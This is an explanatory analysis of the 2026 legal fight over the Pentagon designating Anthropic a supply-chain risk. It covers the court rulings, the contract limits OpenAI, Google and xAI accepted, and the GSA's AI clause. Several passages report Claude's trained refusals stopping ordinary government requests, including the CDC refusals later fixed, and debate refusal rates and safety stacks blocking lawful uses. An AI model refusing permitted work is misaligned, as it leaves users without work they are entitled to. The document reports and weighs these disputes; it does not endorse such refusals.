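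That future dependence is the best argument for the Pentagon's position. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses once its technology is critical to a mission, because commanders then cannot be sure what they may do with it.

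One of the appeals judges, Gregory Katsas, pointed out at the same hearing that the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model even if Anthropic had no switch. But other developers' models are unpredictable too, and this unpredictability supports Anthropic's refusal to let Claude choose targets without human control.

Judge Rita Lin of the California court wrote in March that if the Pentagon's concern was the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Amodei had promised to help with the transition and to keep Claude available, on the broad terms he had proposed, for as long as the military needed it.

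Under the offer, the two bans would have stayed in force while the Pentagon looked for a replacement. Hegseth's timetable allowed six months for the change, and American forces were in active operations at the time. But Amodei knew of no operation that the bans had obstructed, and the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Keeping the bans therefore seems to have posed little immediate military difficulty. The Pentagon was mainly protecting its freedom to change its mind about those uses, which Anthropic wanted to guard against.

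### Whether the law is a sufficient limit

Anthropic's claim that a seller may decline unsafe uses is strongest for weapons. The company trained Claude and has seen how it fails. Its refusal is like a manufacturer's refusal to certify a helicopter engine for flights in heavy sand, which would not take military decisions away from the air force.

The comparison has limits, though. The Pentagon runs its own tests on each new version of Claude, in conditions meant to resemble real use, and its officers answer for what their weapons do. If those tests one day showed that Claude chose targets more accurately than soldiers, the ban would still apply until Anthropic agreed to lift it. An agreement to end the ban once Claude met a set standard of reliability might have suited both sides, and the joint research Amodei offered could have helped them set that standard.

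The Pentagon answered that the law already sets the limits. For autonomous weapons, some of the most important limits are in Directive 3000.09, a policy that the department writes for itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) requires the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore give Anthropic little lasting assurance about autonomous weapons, because the department could relax the directive after signing.

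The surveillance dispute is about gaps in the law. As Amodei pointed out, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The intelligence agencies have acknowledged that this raises privacy concerns. The labor needed to analyze such data used to limit what officials could do with it. Suppose an analyst needs one working day to turn a person's purchased records into a profile. A million profiles would take 4,000 analysts about a year, and few agencies could spare that many. A model could do the same work at a small fraction of the cost, and buying the records would still be legal.

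This is a good reason to doubt that "lawful" means "acceptable" here, but a weaker reason to let Anthropic decide which uses to allow. Congress can restrict the purchase of data, and members of both parties have opposed the practice. Anthropic's ban binds only users of Claude, so an agency that wanted to build the profiles could turn to a supplier with no such rule. A company may still refuse to take part in something it considers a threat to liberty, even if its refusal does not prevent it, and the Pentagon was likewise entitled to buy from another supplier.

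The June memorandum bars national-security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but it does not restrict lawful analysis of purchased records. It is much stricter about suppliers. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, to disable it, or to change it materially without the government's approval. Anthropic's ban exists only on paper and gives the company no technical means of doing any of this, although an agency might argue that a right to enforce the ban counts as such a capability.

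Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* dates the memorandum to 6 June and says it lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy. The White House went further, telling the responsible officials to order such terminations as far as the law allows, including where the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions for critical work, each lasting up to a year.

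## The court rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The two designations had to be challenged in separate courts, and Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in one case, and the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (D.C. Circuit) ruled for the Pentagon in the other. As of early December 2026, no higher court is known to have changed or suspended either ruling. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work, but the government cannot enforce its wider bans.

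### Two statutes and two courts

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that buying computer equipment from a global industry exposed the military to attack. It lets the Secretary of War exclude a supplier from "national security systems", such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The exclusion must address a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on or degrade it. In 2012 the Pentagon identified foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the likely culprits.

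The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is worded more broadly. It covers risks from "any person", including the risk that the person will "otherwise manipulate" a product's design, operation or maintenance to manipulate how it works. A loyal American company is a person that shapes the design of its own product, even though it is not an adversary in any ordinary sense.

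Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Under § 3252 the Secretary must also consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Under § 4713 an agency must warn the supplier and let it respond before excluding it, but the agency can postpone this step if an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action.

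An exclusion under § 3252 covers equipment and services for national security systems, but not equipment that a contractor buys incidentally. Under § 4713, an agency can refuse to contract with a supplier and stop its other contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency. Neither statute lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from doing any business with the supplier, as Hegseth tried to do.

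A supplier has 60 days to challenge a § 4713 exclusion and can do so only in the D.C. Circuit. Lin could hear the challenges to the § 3252 designation, President Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Neither court had much precedent. Lawfare counted only one publicly reported use of either statute before the Anthropic dispute.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions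 of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the final ruling on 27 August, after the government had filed the full record of its decision. Lin called that record "slim" because Michael's memorandum contained the government's entire rationale.

Anthropic's main claim was that the government had punished it for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. It had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that nothing said in connection with a contract negotiation could count as protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern. She relied on officials' statements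 as evidence of the motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the two bans for two years while praising Claude, and nobody there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have prevented the designation. Her second reason is weaker than the first, since an official might reasonably think that a supplier who accepts the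 terms is less likely to undermine them.

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it uses its power over the public. Lin decided that this extra freedom did not apply, because Trump's order covered agencies with no military role and Hegseth's ban covered contractors' private business. She added that Anthropic would have won even if it had applied, because the measures went far beyond the hypothetical danger that the company might poison a model. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

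Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which faulted the Pentagon for labelling Hesai a "Chinese military company" without giving it that chance. With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that Anthropic was able to disable Claude during an operation. Lin also saw no urgency, because the Pentagon decides when to start using each new version.

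Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. Michael had argued that the company met it because its limits gave it an "operational veto". Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and thought Michael's reading would let the Pentagon treat any stubborn supplier as an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth did not discuss milder measures in his letters to Congress, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, instead of the Under Secretary for Intelligence. The government called these errors harmless. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, although he had never withdrawn it.

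A court can also strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency's reasons do not fit the evidence. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had probably come up with its reasons to justify a decision it had already made. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael completed his memorandum on Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal papers on Tuesday. The reasons then changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the danger of future updates. Meanwhile other officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, which made it hard to believe that the government saw the company as a saboteur.

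Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that he lacked authority. Anthropic also claimed that individual agencies had acted without legal authority when they dropped Claude. It won this claim against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against five, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. It lost every claim against four more bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, because nothing showed that they had carried out the orders.

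Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive set aside, and to a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried out the orders. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. Agencies may still end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons.

On 2 April, the government appealed against the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The August judgment has since replaced the temporary injunction, so the government would normally have to appeal against the judgment itself. No Ninth Circuit decision on the injunction or the judgment has been reported.

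### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the court considered the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April (order on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket). They did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful, and called the legal questions "novel and difficult". They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but thought it would be worse to make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. They also noted evidence that the dispute had helped Anthropic's business, including Amodei's remark to employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes".

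The judges sped up the case and told both sides to explain whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing on 19 May, Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the Pentagon had the milder option of not buying Claude (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Swingle, for the government, replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

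On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a risk covered by § 4713. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the opinion among the case documents.

The majority's argument starts with how Anthropic trains Claude before delivering it. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written constitution, under which it should balance helpfulness against harm and respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Katsas quoted Amodei's description of the result as an "identity, character, values, and personality". He wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contractual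 bans applied to a military operation overseas. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

On this reasoning, Anthropic can be a risk even without a hidden switch, because it influences the model before the Pentagon receives it. For example, if a military planner asked Claude to help choose targets, the answer might depend on how Anthropic had trained the model to weigh the possible harm. The Pentagon could test many such requests in advance, but not all of them.

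This is a real difficulty, but in San Francisco the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed any of Claude's refusals. It might have given the Pentagon a stronger claim to have refusals fixed, but Anthropic had already fixed the ones affecting the CDC. The majority's evidence supports careful testing more clearly than exclusion.

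The meaning of "manipulate" is also in question. In ordinary speech the word often suggests something underhand, and in § 4713 it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it is natural to read the whole list as covering hostile acts. But Congress also wrote "any person" where the older statute has "adversary", which suggests that it wanted a wider law. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind support the opposite reading.

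The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's long essay in January, and acted only when he finally refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful. He also found that the Pentagon had met the requirements of due process by promptly telling Anthropic about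 the exclusion and then letting it respond.

Henderson dissented on the ground that § 4713 did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. Only two appeals judges have ruled on Anthropic's free-speech argument so far, and both rejected it.

### Where the courts disagree

The two courts interpreted different statutes, so both could be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic might fall under § 4713, which covers any person who manipulates a product, but not under § 3252, which covers adversaries who subvert systems. Lin had no power to cancel the § 4713 exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the § 3252 designation.

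The courts disagree more directly about the evidence. Lin found that the CDC refusals came from using the wrong version of Claude, a problem that had been solved, and that the question about the overseas operation was a single remark that had no consequences. The D.C. Circuit majority treated refusals of government requests and the dispute over the operation as support for the Pentagon's doubts. Both courts owed the Pentagon deference on national security, but Lin would not defer to a prediction of sabotage for which she found no basis.

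The two rulings conflict most clearly over why the Pentagon acted. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's speech could not be the cause, because the company had spoken out for years without punishment. Lin applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's two bans, which had also been in place for years, and concluded that the bans alone could not be the cause. The timing cannot settle this, because Amodei refused the Pentagon's final demand and criticised it in the same public statement on 26 February, a day before the punishment. Unlike the D.C. Circuit, Lin was also judging an order to agencies such as the Treasury and a ban on contractors' private dealings. A wish to make an example of Anthropic explains those measures better than a concern about military software does.

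The courts also differ on when Anthropic should have been heard. Lin found no emergency that justified designating the company before hearing from it. The D.C. Circuit accepted notice and a hearing after the designation, under a statute that expressly allows this in urgent cases. The urgency is hard to see, given that Michael was still negotiating after the designation and Hegseth had allowed six months for the phase-out.

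Nobody in either case disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to do so, and Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous.

### What contractors may do with Claude

The § 4713 exclusion has remained in effect since March because the D.C. Circuit never suspended it. The Pentagon may refuse to buy Claude, and its contractors may not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. But the D.C. Circuit noted in April that the exclusion does not cover contractors' work for other customers.

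Suppose an engineering firm designs radar parts for the Pentagon and pumps for a city water company. Its engineers may use Claude for the pumps but not for the radar parts, and the firm can presumably use it for payroll. If the firm also does research for the Department of Energy, it may use Claude for that too, unless that department lawfully imposes its own restriction.

Shared work is harder to classify. The firm might have used Claude a year ago to write software for testing pumps, and now want to test radar parts with the same software. Trade associations told Lin in a brief that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the September ruling has added to contractors'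 uncertainty. A cautious firm would keep Claude out of anything it might later sell to the Pentagon, so the exclusion probably affects more work than it formally covers.

Lin's ruling stops civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's order, so they may buy Claude but do not have to. The head of another agency could still use § 4713 against Anthropic after making the required findings.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself lift the Pentagon's exclusion.

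### What the rulings mean for usage policies

A developer that insists on a usage policy usually explains why some uses are unsafe and refuses to sell without a promise to avoid them. Both courts treat the explanation as speech protected by the First Amendment, at least when it concerns a public question such as autonomous weapons. Both also accept that the government can respond to the refusal by buying from another company, so the developer has no First Amendment right to a government contract on its terms.

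The courts disagree on whether the refusal can also count against the developer as evidence of risk. Lin saw no connection between sabotage and openly insisting on a contract term, and thought a supplier that states its limits in advance is behaving quite unlike a saboteur. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the usage policy together with Claude's trained restrictions and the earlier disputes, and did not hold that every usage policy makes its author a security risk. But that combination would not be hard to find at other developers, since a developer that bans a use by contract will often train its model to refuse related requests.

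Exclusion under § 4713 could cost a developer more than losing its own Pentagon contract, because it also loses business from every contractor that uses its model for Pentagon work. The D.C. Circuit's reading matters more for future disputes than Lin's, because every challenge to a § 4713 exclusion must go to that court, while Lin's reading of § 3252 does not bind other judges. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court changes the result, an agency that wants to exclude an American developer has an obvious reason to use § 4713.

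The majority's reasoning may also discourage developers from being open about how they train their models. Katsas took much of his evidence about Claude's built-in values from Anthropic's accounts of how it trained Claude. A developer that trained similar values into its model but wrote less about them would have given the Pentagon less to cite, though its model would be no more predictable.

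## The limits other developers agreed with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and published part of the text the next day. It accepted the "all lawful uses" standard that Anthropic had refused, but said it had secured both of Anthropic's limits and an additional limit of its own. Google, xAI and others also accepted the standard, though much less is public about what they signed.

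### OpenAI's terms beside Anthropic's

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. The contract first permits the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", operational requirements and established safety protocols, and then qualifies that permission with these limits.

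OpenAI's clause on weapons says the system may not independently direct them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic wanted a ban on lethal autonomous warfare without that condition. If department policy let a certain drone attack without a human decision, OpenAI's clause would allow its model to direct the drone, but Anthropic's proposed ban would not. OpenAI's limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that existing rules already reserve for a person. Anthropic had not raised high-stakes decisions as an issue.

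On surveillance, OpenAI's first text required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other listed authorities. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Anthropic had asked for a ban on mass surveillance of Americans even where it was legal. Critics quickly pointed out the difference, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Michael at the Pentagon.

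On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second extends this to deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The two sides had not formally signed the new wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it a day later. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract excluded the intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

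OpenAI's terms look stronger on enforcement. It supplies the model only through the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the classifiers and other software that check how people use the model. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI argued that other laboratories had weakened their technical safeguards for national-security work and relied mainly on usage policies. This fairly describes Claude Gov, where Anthropic could neither read nor block prompts.

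But the same controls are in tension with the permission at the top of the contract. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government procurement at George Washington University, asks in *Military AI Policy by Contract* which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. Tillipman sees Hegseth's January order to use models without usage-policy constraints as a sign of the Pentagon's answer. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he expected to rely on the quality of the models as much as on the contract.

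The conflict has sharpened since the White House's June memorandum, which included a rule against suppliers that can block a system the military depends on. A safety stack that OpenAI controls seems closer to giving a supplier that power than Anthropic's two written bans were. The Pentagon has not publicly explained how it reconciled OpenAI's control with the rule.

### Limits that move with the law

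Some of OpenAI's limits, such as the weapons clause, restate a legal requirement, so they may weaken if Congress amends a statute or the Pentagon rewrites a policy. Others bind the Pentagon whatever the law allows. The cloud-only rule is one of these, because no change in the law would entitle the Pentagon to a copy of the model to install on a drone.

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part. Its requirement for testing before deployment cites the 25 January 2023 version of the department's weapons directive, 3000.09. But the key clause, which applies when "Department policy requires human control", gives no date for that policy. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that contracts do not usually freeze the law at the time of signing,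 whatever OpenAI intended. The missing date may soon matter, because the White House ordered an update of the directive in June.

Freezing the law would also preserve its gaps. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a July letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). The 2023 directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department decides which levels are appropriate.

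OpenAI also argues that the cloud-only rule prevents fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board. This is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for one that stays connected, since a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to simpler software on the drone.

A clause that restates the law still has some value, because OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the clause. Without it, OpenAI might have no grounds to complain.

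### An example with bought location data

Suppose a Pentagon office outside the intelligence agencies buys a year of location records for a million phones in an American city. The records have no names, but a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to match to a person. An analyst wants to use a model to find everyone who visited a foreign consulate and work out where they live.

The government can buy such records without a warrant. Fortune (2026) calls the legality of analysing Americans' data on a large scale "murky", but the Pentagon would be the first to judge whether the project was lawful. An "all lawful uses" clause alone would therefore probably let the project go ahead. OpenAI's original wording would add little protection if the department's lawyers found a foreign-intelligence purpose and decided that the work complied with the listed authorities.

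The March wording is an improvement because it expressly covers purchased data. Tracing every visitor to the consulate is deliberate tracking, and many of the visitors will be Americans. But the analyst could instead ask for phones that move like those of known foreign agents, and the model might also return profiles of 300 Americans. The Pentagon could then say it had not intended to monitor those people. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may make compliance depend on how officials describe a task, unless the contract also covers results they could have foreseen. A former Pentagon official called such caveats "the get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept.

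The first of the March sentences opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which may simply reinforce the ban. Tillipman reads it as letting the Pentagon interpret the ban according to its own view of the law, in which case even this limit could change.

Anthropic's ban would probably stop both versions of the project, because it covered mass surveillance whether or not the law allowed it. But it would not clearly stop an official from tracking one American for a month, which OpenAI's amended wording appears to forbid. In that respect, OpenAI obtained a broader promise than the one Anthropic lost its contract over.

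Either company might miss the breach. A table of coordinates and device numbers might not show who owns the phones or where the government got the data, so OpenAI's classifiers could easily let it through. An OpenAI engineer in the same office might ask about this, but nobody at Anthropic would see the table.

### What Google, xAI and others agreed

Before the classified deals, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for unclassified work with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had then signed an agreement to put its model Grok on classified systems and accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI is not known to have published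 any limits of its own.

Google then amended an existing contract in late April to allow Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The contract gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

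Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports, citing an anonymous source, that Google and the Pentagon agreed the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The full terms are secret, but if that condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons, they might allow domestic mass surveillance under human supervision.

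Google has kept firmer control over what it builds itself. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. A company that turns down a project does not have to monitor how the customer uses the result.

Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the classified deal. A similar protest in 2018 led Google to give up Project Maven, its work on drone footage, but this time management kept the agreement (Fortune (2026)). A research scientist at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google defended the agreement as a responsible way to support national security, and listed cybersecurity, logistics and translation among its uses.

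Staff at OpenAI objected too. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's March amendment to this backlash rather than to any legal review. Altman conceded that the deal had been "rushed", but he also told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Public pressure can evidently change a contract's wording in the first few days, while the company still wants to repair its reputation.

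On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gives no other terms. In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts, whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether any had received an offer that the Pentagon denied to Anthropic.

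### The civilian contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to extend the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the agency's March 2026 draft clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms. Under the draft, a system could not refuse to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

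GSA dropped the broad licence after industry objected. Its June redraft limited the government to uses within the scope of each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). In late September GSA adopted a revised version as a "class deviation", a policy that contracting officers can apply before formal rulemaking, and the clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not report that GSA restored the broad licence.

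Under the adopted clause, contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a language model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes it perform worse, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. The clause covers AI that the government buys, but generally not tools that contractors use only internally.

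The adopted clause still takes precedence over any conflicting company policy or terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A usage policy can therefore still apply where it doesn't conflict with the clause. For example, a developer that bans election propaganda could probably keep the ban in a contract for summarising tax guidance, but could not use its policy to block the government's tests.

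### From a published policy to a private contract

Usage policies are public, so anyone can complain when a company changes one, but a negotiated contract may stay hidden even from Congress. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual federal purchasing rules and are exempt from disclosure on the government's spending website, according to Poulson. The Intercept had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

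The released papers include OpenAI's amendment of 27 February. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet produced their classified-network agreements, which may contain one. OpenAI's amendment also lets its engineers work with combatant commands to help personnel use the system. OpenAI presents these engineers as a safeguard, but people whose job is to make the system useful to a commander may be reluctant to report that commander.

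Another released document called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the language. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI's account may well be right, but if the government's lawyer was unsure which version both sides had signed, an outsider has little chance of checking whether either side is keeping to it.

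Negotiation also produces different rules for different customers. A company's bargaining position depends partly on how the government buys the model. Most federal purchases of AI follow rules for commercial products, under which the government is meant to accept ordinary commercial terms (Washington Technology, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, 2026). In an Other Transaction agreement, the parties must negotiate the protections themselves. If the military gets the model through another contractor's product, as it did with Claude through Palantir, the developer's limits may depend on its separate agreement with that contractor.

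Tillipman (2026) points out in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the government is an unusually strong negotiator because it is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and controls who may sell to it. It could use this strength to pressure developers into nominally voluntary reviews of new models. Having several suppliers strengthens its position further. Warren cited reports that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard.

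Once the military is using the model, the developer may not know enough about that use to enforce the limits it negotiated. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A developer that discovers a breach has weak remedies. Under ordinary federal contracts, it usually has to keep working and claim money later. If the agreement allows termination, the developer could end it, but the misuse would already have happened.

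### Whether contracts are a poor way to govern

Tillipman mainly criticizes these contracts for settling public questions without public deliberation. They bind only their signatories, who can amend them privately. Someone whose location records the Pentagon analyses has no say in the terms and probably no way to enforce them. She also considers the contracts lopsided because they constrain suppliers much more than the government. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, she said that a deal negotiated by one agency can become the administration's policy, which leads other agencies to seek exceptions.

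One argument for contractual limits is that Congress has set few substantive limits on military AI, and contractual ones are better than none in the meantime. OpenAI's ban on tracking Americans with purchased data at least addresses a practice that the law permits. Procurement can also shape a system earlier than legal review does. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments should write their legal and policy aims into technical requirements, so that these aims influence a weapon's design before anyone deploys it.

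That argument works best when the government wants the limits. If the Pentagon wanted human approval for every strike, it could require this of all its suppliers and have its own inspectors check. But in the 2026 negotiations, the Pentagon wanted to remove the limits that the developers wanted. The developers could keep only the limits they could negotiate, and a rival could always accept weaker ones.

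Congress could set a limit that applies to every supplier and survives a change of president. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" meant to give the person approving an attack enough time to think. OpenAI could ask for this rule in its next contract, but the Pentagon could still use Grok for strikes that needed faster approval.

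## OpenAI's identity checks for cybersecurity work

OpenAI negotiated its terms with the Pentagon in a private contract. For cybersecurity work, companies and members of the public can apply through a standing process that determines how much help each user can get with hacking.

The wording of a request rarely shows whether the sender has permission. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk therefore depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

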